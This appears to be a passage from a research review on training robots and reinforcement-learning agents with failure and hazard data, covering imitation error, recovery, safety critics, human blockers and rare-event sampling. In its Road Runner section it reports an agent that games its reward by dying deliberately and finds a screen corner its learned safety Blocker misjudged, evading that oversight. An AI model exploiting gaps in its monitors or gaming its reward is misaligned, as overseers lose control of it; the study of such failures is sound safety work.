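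### Why robots are harder

A policy can copy an expert's choice of word or button exactly, but a steering angle or gripper position can take any value in a range, so the policy's copy is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step enlarged an error by a tenth, an error of 0.1 millimetres would exceed a metre after 100 steps.

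This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance dies away by itself. The proof uses two possible machines that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which machine the policy is controlling, and a policy that copies the expert well enough will destabilise one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not copy the expert.

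The proof covers every learning method that uses only the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the state. More complex policies can sometimes avoid the problem. If the system is unstable, no policy trained only on the expert's trajectories can reliably avoid it. These are worst cases, which is why Foster and colleagues could get good results on the walking task.

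Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data is spread widely enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this into practical advice. In stable systems, the policy only needs to predict several actions at once and carry them out without taking new observations in between. In other systems, the developer can add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, so the recording includes the expert's corrections.

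Zhang and colleagues conclude that for continuous actions, training data must cover the surroundings of the expert's path as well as the path itself. They find the usual theoretical measure of coverage too weak. By that measure, an expert's data has the best possible coverage because it includes everywhere a perfect policy would go. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert repeatedly. With a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse than noise, partly because the half-trained policies produced poor data.

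This may help developers who don't want a robot to practise failing, because the noise is random and small and an expert stays in control throughout. But the proof assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances, and it doesn't cover large ones, such as another car forcing the robot off the road.

### Repairing a robot model's failures

In *Agentic-Teacher*, Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of demonstrations that were too clean. In simulation, they ran π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, 50 times on each task. They then gave the failures to a coding agent based on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

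For each failure, the agent looked for the moment when things first went wrong. A robot might drop a bowl, for example, because of a poor grip much earlier. The agent then wrote a program to finish the task from that moment, tested it in the simulator and revised it until it worked. Teng and colleagues joined the successful repairs to the model's own movements up to that moment and trained the model on the result.

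They tested how they should prepare these repairs by adding one processing step at a time. All the trajectories were successful.

| Preparation of the repairs | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random noise added to arm movements | 81% |
| Also removed frames with almost no movement | 89% |
| Also removed trajectories unlike the model's own behaviour | 95% |

The unprocessed movements were smooth and repetitive. Teng and colleagues think the model made small errors, drifted into states the programs had never visited, and could not get back. To produce more variety, they ran the programs again with noise that persisted from one step to the next, so the arm wandered instead of trembling.

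The last step filtered out trajectories whose actions the original model predicted with unusually high error. This left 110 of the 120 trajectories, and success rose by 6 points. Wider coverage and filtering both helped, though coverage made by far the larger difference. Because each step built on the one before, the experiment can't show what the filter would have done without the noise. A stricter cut-off might have been harmful, since the model may be poor at predicting the corrections it most needs to learn.

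Teng and colleagues also compared the full method with training on the model's own successes alone, which is outcome filtering in its simplest form.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on its successes | Trained on its successes and repaired failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

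On LIBERO-10, the model trained on successes alone had 10 more successes in 500 runs than the original, which could easily be chance. On the RoboCasa tasks, the original model never succeeded, so the outcome filter left nothing to train on. The repairs added new demonstrations as well as new states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. But the model did improve on the mistakes that the agent had repaired. In a task with two moka pots, it misaligned the gripper with a pot's handle in 22% of runs before training and in none afterward. Obstructions on the way to the second pot, late in the task, only fell from 10% to 8% of runs.

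### The case for removing poor demonstrations

Filtering has worked well in robotics when the problem is poor technique. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) compared six learning methods on eight tasks, using human demonstrations of varying quality. Its open datasets, known as robomimic, became commonly used to test methods that choose which demonstrations to keep.

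One such method, in *Quality over Quantity* (2026), estimates how much each recorded action helps or harms the trained policy, adds up the estimates for each trajectory, and keeps the best trajectories. It removed failures and other poor demonstrations. Its success rates were up to 23.2% higher in robomimic's simulations and up to 30.0% higher on real robots than those of methods that compare only states and actions.

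Ordinary users are likely to give worse demonstrations than trained operators, so filtering may matter most when they teach a robot at home. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), participants taught a robot arm to open a microwave. For each participant, the researchers trained π0.5, a successor to π0, once on all the demonstrations and once on the best 60%. The filtered version did consistently better, but with only 20 test runs per version, the size of the gain for any one person is uncertain.

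Smoothness is another measure of quality. In *Learning from the Best* (2026), keeping only the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations raised success by 16% on a task called Transport. The paper's explanation also involves compounding error. If one operator picks up a mug by the handle, another by the rim, and a third hesitates halfway, the recordings contain different actions for nearly the same state. The policy copies such data less accurately, and its errors then accumulate.

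This seems to conflict with Agentic-Teacher, where the smoothest data gave the worst result. The results probably differ because the data varied in different ways. Inconsistent actions in the same state make the expert harder to copy, while consistent corrections from many different states teach the policy how to recover. Human demonstrations already cover varied states, so a filter can remove a good deal of inconsistency before coverage becomes too narrow. A program that repeats itself acts consistently but covers too few states. A smoothness score can't distinguish a clumsy movement from a deliberate correction, since both make the path less smooth.

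No single measure of quality works for every task. In three tasks on a real robot arm, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that it was best to remove low-quality demonstrations in one task, those that slid the object in another, and those with misleading coincidences in the third. A developer therefore needs to know what is wrong with the data before choosing a filter.

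### Labelling failures instead of removing them

A developer can also leave poor actions in the data and label them, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence did for its model π∗0.6. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, RECAP. The robot first attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, sometimes taking over to correct a mistake.

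A second network, the value function, then learns from all the attempts to predict how the task will go. Its prediction is the number of steps left until success, with a minus sign, or a large negative number if the attempt is going to fail. The method uses this to calculate the advantage of an action, which is how much better things went than expected:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + prediction after N steps − prediction now.

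Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the value function predicts a return of −100 for a robot folding a shirt. If it predicts −80 ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot has progressed faster than expected. If the shirt has slipped and the prediction is −150, the advantage is −60.

RECAP then adds a short text label to the model's input, marking the action's advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, and learns to produce either kind of action according to the label. When deployed, it always receives the positive label. If the labels are accurate, the model trains on failures without learning to repeat them by default.

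Amin and colleagues compared the result with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and folding varied laundry. In a separate test, they laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the demonstration-trained model often misfolded it. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the model succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that training on labelled failures and successes together can remove a specific fault.

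The closest thing to a test of filtering is a comparison of RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which also copies recorded actions but gives little or no weight to those with a low advantage. Amin and colleagues call this a kind of filtered imitation. Trained on the same robot data, it folded T-shirts and shorts with reasonable success but much more slowly than RECAP. But the two methods started from different versions of the model, and only RECAP's version had already learned to use the labels. A cleaner test would train RECAP with and without the failed attempts.

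RECAP does not always help immediately. When the robot assembled cardboard boxes, completions per hour fell after the first round of 600 independent attempts and 360 with human corrections, and doubled only after a second round.

### Going back before going forward

Human corrections have limits. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it doesn't teach finer points such as speed. Hu and colleagues found that what the person does after taking over also matters. Usually the person continues the task from the awkward position the robot has reached, but in Hu and colleagues' method the person first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task and ends the episode.

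Moving back undoes progress, so a filter that scored trajectories by efficiency would probably remove it. But it may be the easier skill to learn. A shirt can lie in many positions from which a robot could try to put it on a hanger, while only a few final positions count as success. Returning to any of the starting positions therefore requires less precision than rescuing a bad attempt. It also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the robot always gets back safely, its chance of succeeding within k attempts is

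1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.6, this is 60% for one attempt and about 94% for three.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on real robots that hung shirts, sealed containers and packed takeaway boxes, and on a simulated assembly task. They report that it outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data and collection time, and that success rose steadily with the number of recoveries the robot made. Earlier policies hung a T-shirt successfully only about 75% of the time, even after more than 5,000 demonstrations. This supports the team's view that additional flawless data would not have closed the gap.

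*Recova* trains one policy to do the task, using successful attempts and ordinary demonstrations, and a separate policy to restore the scene after a failure, using demonstrations of recovery. This could suit a developer who worries that recovery data will make the main policy clumsy. The robot first learns to recover in simulation, because exploring failures on real hardware requires frequent resets and can damage objects.

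### Tests that leave out recovery

Studies that favour filtering mostly report how often a robot completes its task, and few tests would show whether it had lost the ability to recover from mistakes. According to *CARE* (2026), most robot benchmarks start from fixed positions and offer little support for testing recovery from a failure partway through a task. Filtering could therefore raise a robot's score while removing the few examples of recovery from its training data.

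One study that did measure recovery found little of it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested four models on an inexpensive robot arm and counted how often each recovered, without help, from a recoverable mistake. The rate was 30.8% for π0.5, 20.5% for Wall-X, 6.5% for ACT and 3.2% for SmolVLA. The counts are small. ACT recovered from 2 of 31 such mistakes, and from none of 17 on one packing task. The models differed in both design and training, so the study can't show how much of the difference in recovery comes from data.

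None of these robotics studies seems to have removed the recoveries from a dataset, retrained the policy and measured what it lost. Most also concern mistakes that a robot can safely repeat, such as a missed grasp. For a hazard, u may be large and a second attempt may be impossible, so avoiding the mistake matters more than recovering from it.

Data on recovering from hazards would still be valuable. Content filtering would discard the escapes, and outcome filtering would keep them but introduce survivorship bias. A developer could avoid both problems by using the data twice, as RECAP does. The value function would train on every episode, including the disasters, to learn how likely each situation is to end badly, while the policy would copy only the actions that led out of danger.

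## Learning to avoid danger with little or no contact with it

Records of past disasters are the surest way to learn how they begin, but for a real car or a surgical robot even one disaster may be too many. The problem is sharpest in reinforcement learning, where it is called safe exploration, because some actions an agent might try are unacceptable. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for model-free agents, which learn how good each action is without learning to predict its effects. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

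Several methods reduce an agent's contact with danger, but each still gets information about it from sources such as a person's judgement, staged accidents, the mechanics of a car or the habits of careful experts.

### Maximising reward under a limit on harm

The standard formulation, constrained reinforcement learning, gives the agent two signals at each step t: a reward r, and a cost c for harm, such as 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. The agent should then

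maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t], subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d.

E means the average over many episodes, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and d is the limit on harm. If a crash counts as 1 unit of harm and ends the episode, a limit of 0.01 allows the agent to crash in one episode out of 100. A stricter version allows no violations.

Many methods handle the limit by training on r − λ·c, raising the penalty weight λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent stays within it. But the agent has to violate the limit before the penalty has any effect, so this formulation specifies a safe final policy but doesn't make training safe.

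Some methods therefore add a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of a future violation if the agent takes a given action now. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where s is the current situation, a is the action, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. If a violation is already happening, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the average value at the next step, multiplied by γ_risk. When γ_risk is 1, the result is the probability that a violation ever happens. Lower settings give less weight to distant violations.

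For one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and treated any action scoring above 0.3 as dangerous. An action sure to cause a collision five steps later scores 0.8^5 = 0.33 and counts as dangerous, but at six steps it scores 0.26 and does not. If the chance of the collision is 50%, the action counts as dangerous only if the collision is at most two steps away.

The same equation shows how outcome filtering would affect a safety critic. If a filter removes every violation, c is 0 throughout the data, and each estimate must equal 0.8 times the average estimate at the next step. This is possible only if every estimate is 0, so the critic would rate every near miss left in the data as perfectly safe.

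### How an improving agent filters its own data

A similar gap can appear even without filtering. Many reinforcement learning agents store past steps in a replay buffer, from which the training procedure draws random samples. The buffer often holds only the most recent steps. As the agent improves, it has fewer disasters, and new safe steps replace the old disasters in the buffer.

Suppose a buffer holds an agent's latest 10,000 steps, and early in training the agent falls off a cliff once every 50 steps. The buffer then contains about 200 falls, and a training sample of 100 steps includes two on average. Once the agent falls only once every 20,000 steps, the buffer contains half a fall on average, and about 61% of the time it contains none. If the agent stops falling altogether, the last fall leaves the buffer 10,000 steps later. After that, nothing in the data discourages the agent from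 going back to the edge.

A buffer ten times larger would hold about five falls at that stage and would almost never be without one. But if the agent improved to one fall in a million steps, the larger buffer would contain no falls 90% of the time. Storing everything doesn't solve the problem either, because 200 early falls are 0.02% of the data after a million steps and 0.0002% after 100 million.

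In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed this happening in a simple game. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. It earns more reward the higher it stands, but it dies if it goes over the edge. The best policy is to move left when above a certain height and to move right when below it. They trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. The DQN quickly learned to keep the player on the hill, but with further training it came to always move right, and the player went over the edge.

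A neural network can forget in this way because it uses the same parameters for all positions, so training on the middle of the hill also changes its estimates for the edge. Without recent falls to correct them, those estimates can drift upwards. A learner that stored a separate value for each position would not forget in this way.

A very large penalty does not prevent the forgetting. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong and penalised it for moving its paddle into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the agent never completely stopped entering the zone.

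To find out why, they took an agent that had mastered Pong while a separate program blocked its forbidden moves, and counted how often it still attempted them. They varied whether the agent kept learning, and whether it chose its moves partly at random or always made the move to which it gave the highest probability.

| How the agent chose moves | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode after learning stopped |
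|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice therefore explains few of the attempts. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. This is strong evidence of forgetting, though it comes from a single game.

Filtering out an agent's disasters would speed up this loss. The experiments also suggest that training on one batch of disasters early on is not enough, and that the agent has to keep training on them or store what it learned from them elsewhere.

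### Storing the danger in a separate model

Lipton and colleagues chose to store it elsewhere, with a method they call intrinsic fear. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the method copies the last few steps before it into a danger buffer, and it copies earlier steps into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers from each and learns to predict whether a catastrophe is close. Its prediction F, between 0 and 1, lowers the value that the agent learns for an action:

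target = reward + best estimated value at the next step − λ · F(next situation).

Catastrophes are rare, so the danger buffer stays small enough to keep permanently. The method only requires people to recognise a disaster after it happens, not to describe in advance how disasters come about.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 attempts. Agents with a fear model also did far better than the plain DQN at Cart-Pole, a classic test of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The results on three Atari video games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agent with the fear model earned more points and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with the fear model improved rapidly. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the agent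 died about as often as it did without one.

The steps leading up to a disaster mattered more than the disaster itself. Lipton and colleagues found that training the plain DQN on catastrophic states more often did not improve it. In Cart-Pole, some runs still had many failures when the fear model warned only five steps ahead, because by then the pole could no longer be kept upright. A warning of 20 steps worked better. A filter that removes the approach to danger along with the accident would remove the most useful steps here.

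Training an agent to fear danger can also lower its reward. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time near danger, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λ·ε, where λ is the weight of the fear penalty. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. An ambulance driver or a surgical robot has to spend more time near danger, so the guarantee would be much weaker for them.

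### A human who blocks dangerous actions

The fear model still learns from disasters that happen to the agent. Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent them all. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic move with a safe one before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for each blocked move. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent for the remaining 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

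With oversight, the agents never entered the forbidden zone in Pong or shot their own defences in Space Invaders, the two outcomes the researchers had declared catastrophic. Without oversight, agents did so more than 10,000 times in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the zone by agents it had not trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering it. People may therefore need to collect data about a danger only once and can reuse it for other agents.

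The Blocker did worse in the third game, Road Runner. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. Agents can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of that level than by going on to the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, which the Blocker failed to recognise as dangerous. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

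The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This brief correction prevented most of the remaining deaths, but an agent that searches for high scores will also find the gaps in its safety data.

The Blocker needs examples of the agent trying to do something catastrophic, and these become expensive as the agent gets more careful. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person must spend as

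time = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time to judge one step, N is the number of catastrophic attempts that the Blocker needs and ρ is the number of steps that the person watches per attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

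So it makes sense to collect data on danger before an agent becomes safe, or from a different agent that seeks danger out, perhaps in a simulator. Saunders and colleagues suggest both. It may also be possible to learn more from each label. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) compared a blocker built on a learned model of the environment with one that had no such model, after a person had overseen 500, 750, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The model-based blocker was about 20% more accurate on average, and at three of the four step counts it missed no bad action in the test set.

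A last-moment correction could have prevented every catastrophe in the 2017 study. The human overseer only had to recognize when one was about to happen and did not need to be good at the game. An overseer would struggle much more with a mistake whose harm appears hundreds of steps later.

### Staging a few violations in advance

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a small set of deliberate violations to train a safety critic and a recovery policy before the agent began its task. During the task, an ordinary policy proposes each action and the critic scores its risk. If the score is over a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead and tries to return the agent to a safer state.

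To collect the violations, they steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points, or added noise to a robot's movements near objects it could knock over. The table gives the size of the collections and what the agent's later violations had in common. The last column is the share of these later violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | Steps collected in advance | Steps in violation | Later violations during recovery |
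|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 98% |
| The same, with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 | 27% |
| Real surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

The figures in the last column come from a recovery policy that plans with a learned model of the environment, except on the real robot, where the researchers used a policy without such a model.

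Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on the real robot. Five of the six competing methods also took the constraints into account, and most had the same staged violations, so the gain came mainly from using a separate policy for recovery. But the staged data was still essential. When the researchers skipped pretraining, performance on the block-lifting task fell sharply. When they kept pretraining but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task, performance fell much less.

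Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested how much data was needed. On the block-lifting task, 1,000 steps worked well, and performance dropped significantly only with fewer. If violations were as common in those 1,000 steps as in the full dataset, about 18 of them were violations. So few could be enough because toppling a block is one kind of event in one small workspace, and an agent learning to drive in city traffic would need many more. The experiment varied the total amount of data, so it can't show what would happen if a filter removed only the violations.

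The last column of the table separates failures to predict danger from failures to recover from it. In the violations that occurred when the robot lifted a block among fixed objects, the critic had almost always detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, though in some cases the critic may have detected it too late. On the real robot, every violation happened while the critic rated the situation as safe. More examples of danger might fix the prediction failures, but the recovery failures call for practice in recovering from danger, or for a human whom the critic can alert.

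When the recovery policy took over, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the ordinary policy as if its own proposed action had led to the result. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task, because it could not connect its unsafe proposals with the interventions that followed.

### Calculating danger from known motion

A car's motion follows simple mechanics, so a developer can calculate the results of many dangerous manoeuvres without anyone driving them. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, used this to train a driving policy from recorded drives in the CARLA simulator. They assumed that other road users would move exactly as recorded, whatever the car did, so they only had to model the car's own motion. Their model had a handful of parameters, such as the wheelbase and the effect of the throttle. They fitted it to 2,400 frames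 of random steering, accelerating and braking, which is about ten minutes of driving at the frame rate of their other recordings.

For every recorded moment t, they then calculated the value of 28 possible actions, working backwards from later moments to earlier ones:

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(T(s, a), a′),

where s is the car's position, speed and direction, and T(s, a) is where the motion model puts the car after action a. They did this for about 184,000 combinations of position, speed and direction around the car. The recorded driver had been in one of them. Suppose a lorry had stopped in the next lane. The calculation could place the car behind it at 8 metres per second, try all 28 actions and find that braking is best. Finally they trained a policy to pick high-value actions from camera images.

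The calculation needs a definition of danger, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. The car earns reward for keeping to its lane. Near another road user or at a red light, it earns reward for stopping, plus a bonus for braking. These rewards made an explicit penalty for collisions unnecessary.

On NoCrash, a benchmark that ends a drive at any serious collision, the policy completed 96% of the routes through dense traffic in the town where it had trained. A policy trained by imitation completed 75%, and one trained by model-free reinforcement learning completed 63%. In a second town, where only the model-free policy had trained, the three completed 74%, 53% and 33%, respectively.

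The policy's gain on CARLA's public leaderboard came more from driving further along its routes than from driving more safely. It scored 31.4, against 25.0 for the previous leader, which was trained on 40 times as much data. It completed 58% of its routes, against the previous leader's 47%, but their infraction scores, where 1 is perfect, were close (0.56 and 0.52). An imitation-trained policy had a better infraction score, 0.73, but completed only 18% of its routes, so it had less time to break rules.

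Chen and colleagues also trained Dreamer, an agent that practises inside a world model it has learned, on the same recordings. It did much worse than their own policy and completed none of the NoCrash routes. Even with their motion model and the replayed traffic, it managed only straight roads. Knowing the mechanics was therefore not enough, and their own policy also benefited from the exhaustive calculation, which covered turns and recoveries that the recordings rarely contained.

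Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other road users react to the car. A driver whom the car cuts off would brake or swerve, and a pedestrian might freeze, but their method assumes that both carry on as recorded. It can therefore find the danger of driving into someone, but it misjudges danger that depends on how people respond. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes one alternative, a driving policy that trains inside a learned world model and then runs in a real driver-assistance system. A learned model can in principle include reactions, but it may predict too few accidents if the recordings it learned from contain few.

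### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

Careful behaviour is evidence about danger. If a warehouse worker always walks around a patch of floor when the straight route would be faster, an observer can guess that the patch is off limits without seeing anyone step on it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) based a training method, CF-KKT, on this reasoning in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

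The method uses recordings of an expert that never breaks the hidden constraint to learn a model of how the system moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions in short stretches of the recordings and predicts the results with the model. If a changed version would earn more reward than the expert did, the method treats it as unsafe and trains a network to recognise such cases.

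Any alternative that earns more reward than the expert must break the constraint at some point, because the expert is assumed to earn the most reward possible without breaking it. The learned model therefore only has to predict how the system would move and how much reward it would earn, not whether it would crash.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that CF-KKT identified had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trained on behaviour that might break the constraint, averaged 0.43. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its steps inside forbidden areas when it used CF-KKT's maps of them, and 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's.

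Zhang and colleagues also tested five simulated robots. CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, while ICSDICE used those steps and another 200,000 from less careful policies. The team then trained policies on recorded steps, leaving out those that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. Policies trained with CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, CF-KKT led to 3 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, compared with 88 for ICSDICE, but a tenth less reward.

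Filtering made the policy safer here because a separate network had already learned where the danger was. This result does not show that unsafe data is useless, since the two methods differ in much more than their data. Training CF-KKT on increasing amounts of real violations would test whether such data helps.

The method depends on assumptions that are hard to meet outside a simulator. The developer must know the reward that the expert was pursuing, and the expert must pursue it almost perfectly. If the warehouse worker walks around the patch to greet a colleague, the method will mark the patch as dangerous. In one test, the method had to locate a boundary from a single recording, and it placed the boundary at −2.05 when the true value was −3.0. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fitted their optimality conditions less well, so imperfect experts may have caused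 it. For another robot, the method found −2.98.

People give less consistent demonstrations than the programs that often serve as experts. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), no public collection of human demonstrations exists for Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tasks.

*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that follow written instructions. It also generates random alternatives and treats the more efficient ones as violations. Some safe demonstrations teach more about a boundary than others, so *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points that are probably safe but as close as possible to the suspected danger, so that the expert's route runs along its edge. A content filter that removed everything near a hazard would discard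 these demonstrations.

### Learning from a few unsafe recordings

When experts are imperfect or the reward is unknown, an agent can learn from a few real violations instead. *SafeMIL* (2025) notes that records of violations, such as vehicle accidents or toxic chatbot replies that users report, often accumulate anyway. Its method combines a few trajectories that people have marked as undesirable with a large unlabelled collection, and needs no reward or cost for individual steps. Because each label covers a whole trajectory, the method has to compare trajectories to work out which step was at fault.

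The unlabelled collection also contains violations. *OSIL* (2026), which addresses a similar problem, warns against methods that prefer the unlabelled trajectories to the bad ones, because such methods assume that everything unlabelled is safe. A filter that misses some hazards also leaves a developer with unsafe episodes among the unlabelled data. If the developer kept the episodes the filter caught, they could serve as labelled examples for finding the rest.

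*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses demonstrations in which the agent deliberately breaks the rules to learn where the limits are.

### Which knowledge of danger needs contact

An agent can learn what counts as harm without suffering it, but somebody has to define harm for it. In all of these methods, that was done by people or by the experts they chose to copy. The definition took the form of a rule that a lost life is a catastrophe, a person's decision to block a move, a hand-written reward, or an expert's detours.

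Developers can often calculate or infer where danger lies. This works best when the consequences follow from known mechanics, or when near-perfect experts are working towards a known goal. Otherwise, staged violations or a simulator can provide examples of danger, and the number needed depends on how varied the danger is. Other people's reactions are the hardest part to calculate, so developers need recordings of them or a simulator that reproduces them realistically.

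Recovering from danger seems to need the most direct practice. When the block-lifting robot toppled something, its critic had nearly always detected the danger beforehand. Agents can practice in a simulator or with a harmless substitute, but examples of danger alone are unlikely to be enough.

Developers of software agents can calculate some dangers in advance, such as which files a command would delete, and can run risky commands on a disposable copy of a system. Whether the agent had permission to run a command has to be labelled. A filter on the agent's generated experience could therefore do little harm if a separate danger model kept training on everything the filter removed. The Road Runner result is a reason for caution, because the agent explored its way into the one corner of the screen that its danger model had misjudged.

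## Deliberately adding rare hazards in driving and robotics

A danger model needs dangerous episodes to train on, but even unfiltered recordings of ordinary driving contain few of them. Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. Developers therefore deliberately add hazards by repeating rare recordings, altering ordinary ones or staging danger in a simulator. An agent's gains from these additions roughly indicate what it would lose if a filter removed them.

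### Why more driving helps so little

Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) explains why rare events are hard to learn from. Each training step calculates how each example in a batch would change a neural network's parameters, then applies the average. In a batch of ordinary driving, almost no examples contain useful information about safety. The others still push the parameters in various directions, and this noise obscures the effect of the few useful ones.

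Liu and Feng compare the noise when the average includes every example with the noise when the ordinary examples count as zero:

variance with all examples ≥ 10^r × variance with safety-critical examples only,

where r is 6 if one example in a million is safety-critical. To get an equally clear signal from all examples, a developer would need at least a million times as much driving. The proof assumes that the adjustments from ordinary driving average to zero, and that safety-critical examples don't produce larger adjustments than others. Liu and Feng think that the second assumption holds roughly at the start of training, and that neither has to hold exactly for the problem to arise.

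A hazard filter keeps the ordinary examples and removes the critical ones, which is the opposite of what this result supports. If the remaining adjustments average to zero, the agent learns nothing about safety, however much data it has.

Standard methods for unbalanced data usually work for ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to 1, but Liu and Feng put the ratio in safety-critical perception tasks at over a million to 1. The ratio grows as the car improves, much as disasters disappear from an improving agent's replay buffer.

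### Drawing hazards more often

A developer can draw hazards more often than they occur and correct for this with importance weights. If P(x) is how often a situation x occurs on the road and Q(x) is how often it appears in training, its weight is

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and the average of any quantity f over real driving equals the average of w · f over the training sample.

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a close approach, and 5% of close approaches end in a crash. The true rate is 5 crashes per 100,000 situations. A random sample of 1,000 situations would contain no crash about 95% of the time. If the developer makes close approaches 20% of the sample, the sample contains 200 of them and about 10 crashes. Each close approach gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.005 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate. Without weights, the estimate would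 be 1%, or 200 times too high. Sampling close approaches more often also cuts the typical error of the estimate from about 4.5 times the true rate to about a third of it.

Weighting reduces noise but doesn't make hazards count for more, so a developer who wants the agent to be especially good in emergencies may leave the weights out. This does little harm when the agent can see the emergency, because the best response to a braking lorry doesn't depend on how often lorries brake. It does more harm when the danger is hidden, as when a child might be standing behind a parked van. The agent then has to act on how probable the danger is, and unweighted training leads it to overestimate that probability.

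Repeating crashes distorts risk more than repeating close approaches of every outcome. The effect is the reverse of outcome filtering, and the same formula describes it, with the share of crashes kept now greater than 1. Suppose a gap in traffic leads to a crash once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer includes each crash 30 times. The observed rate is

(0.001 × 30) / (0.001 × 30 + 0.999) = 2.9%.

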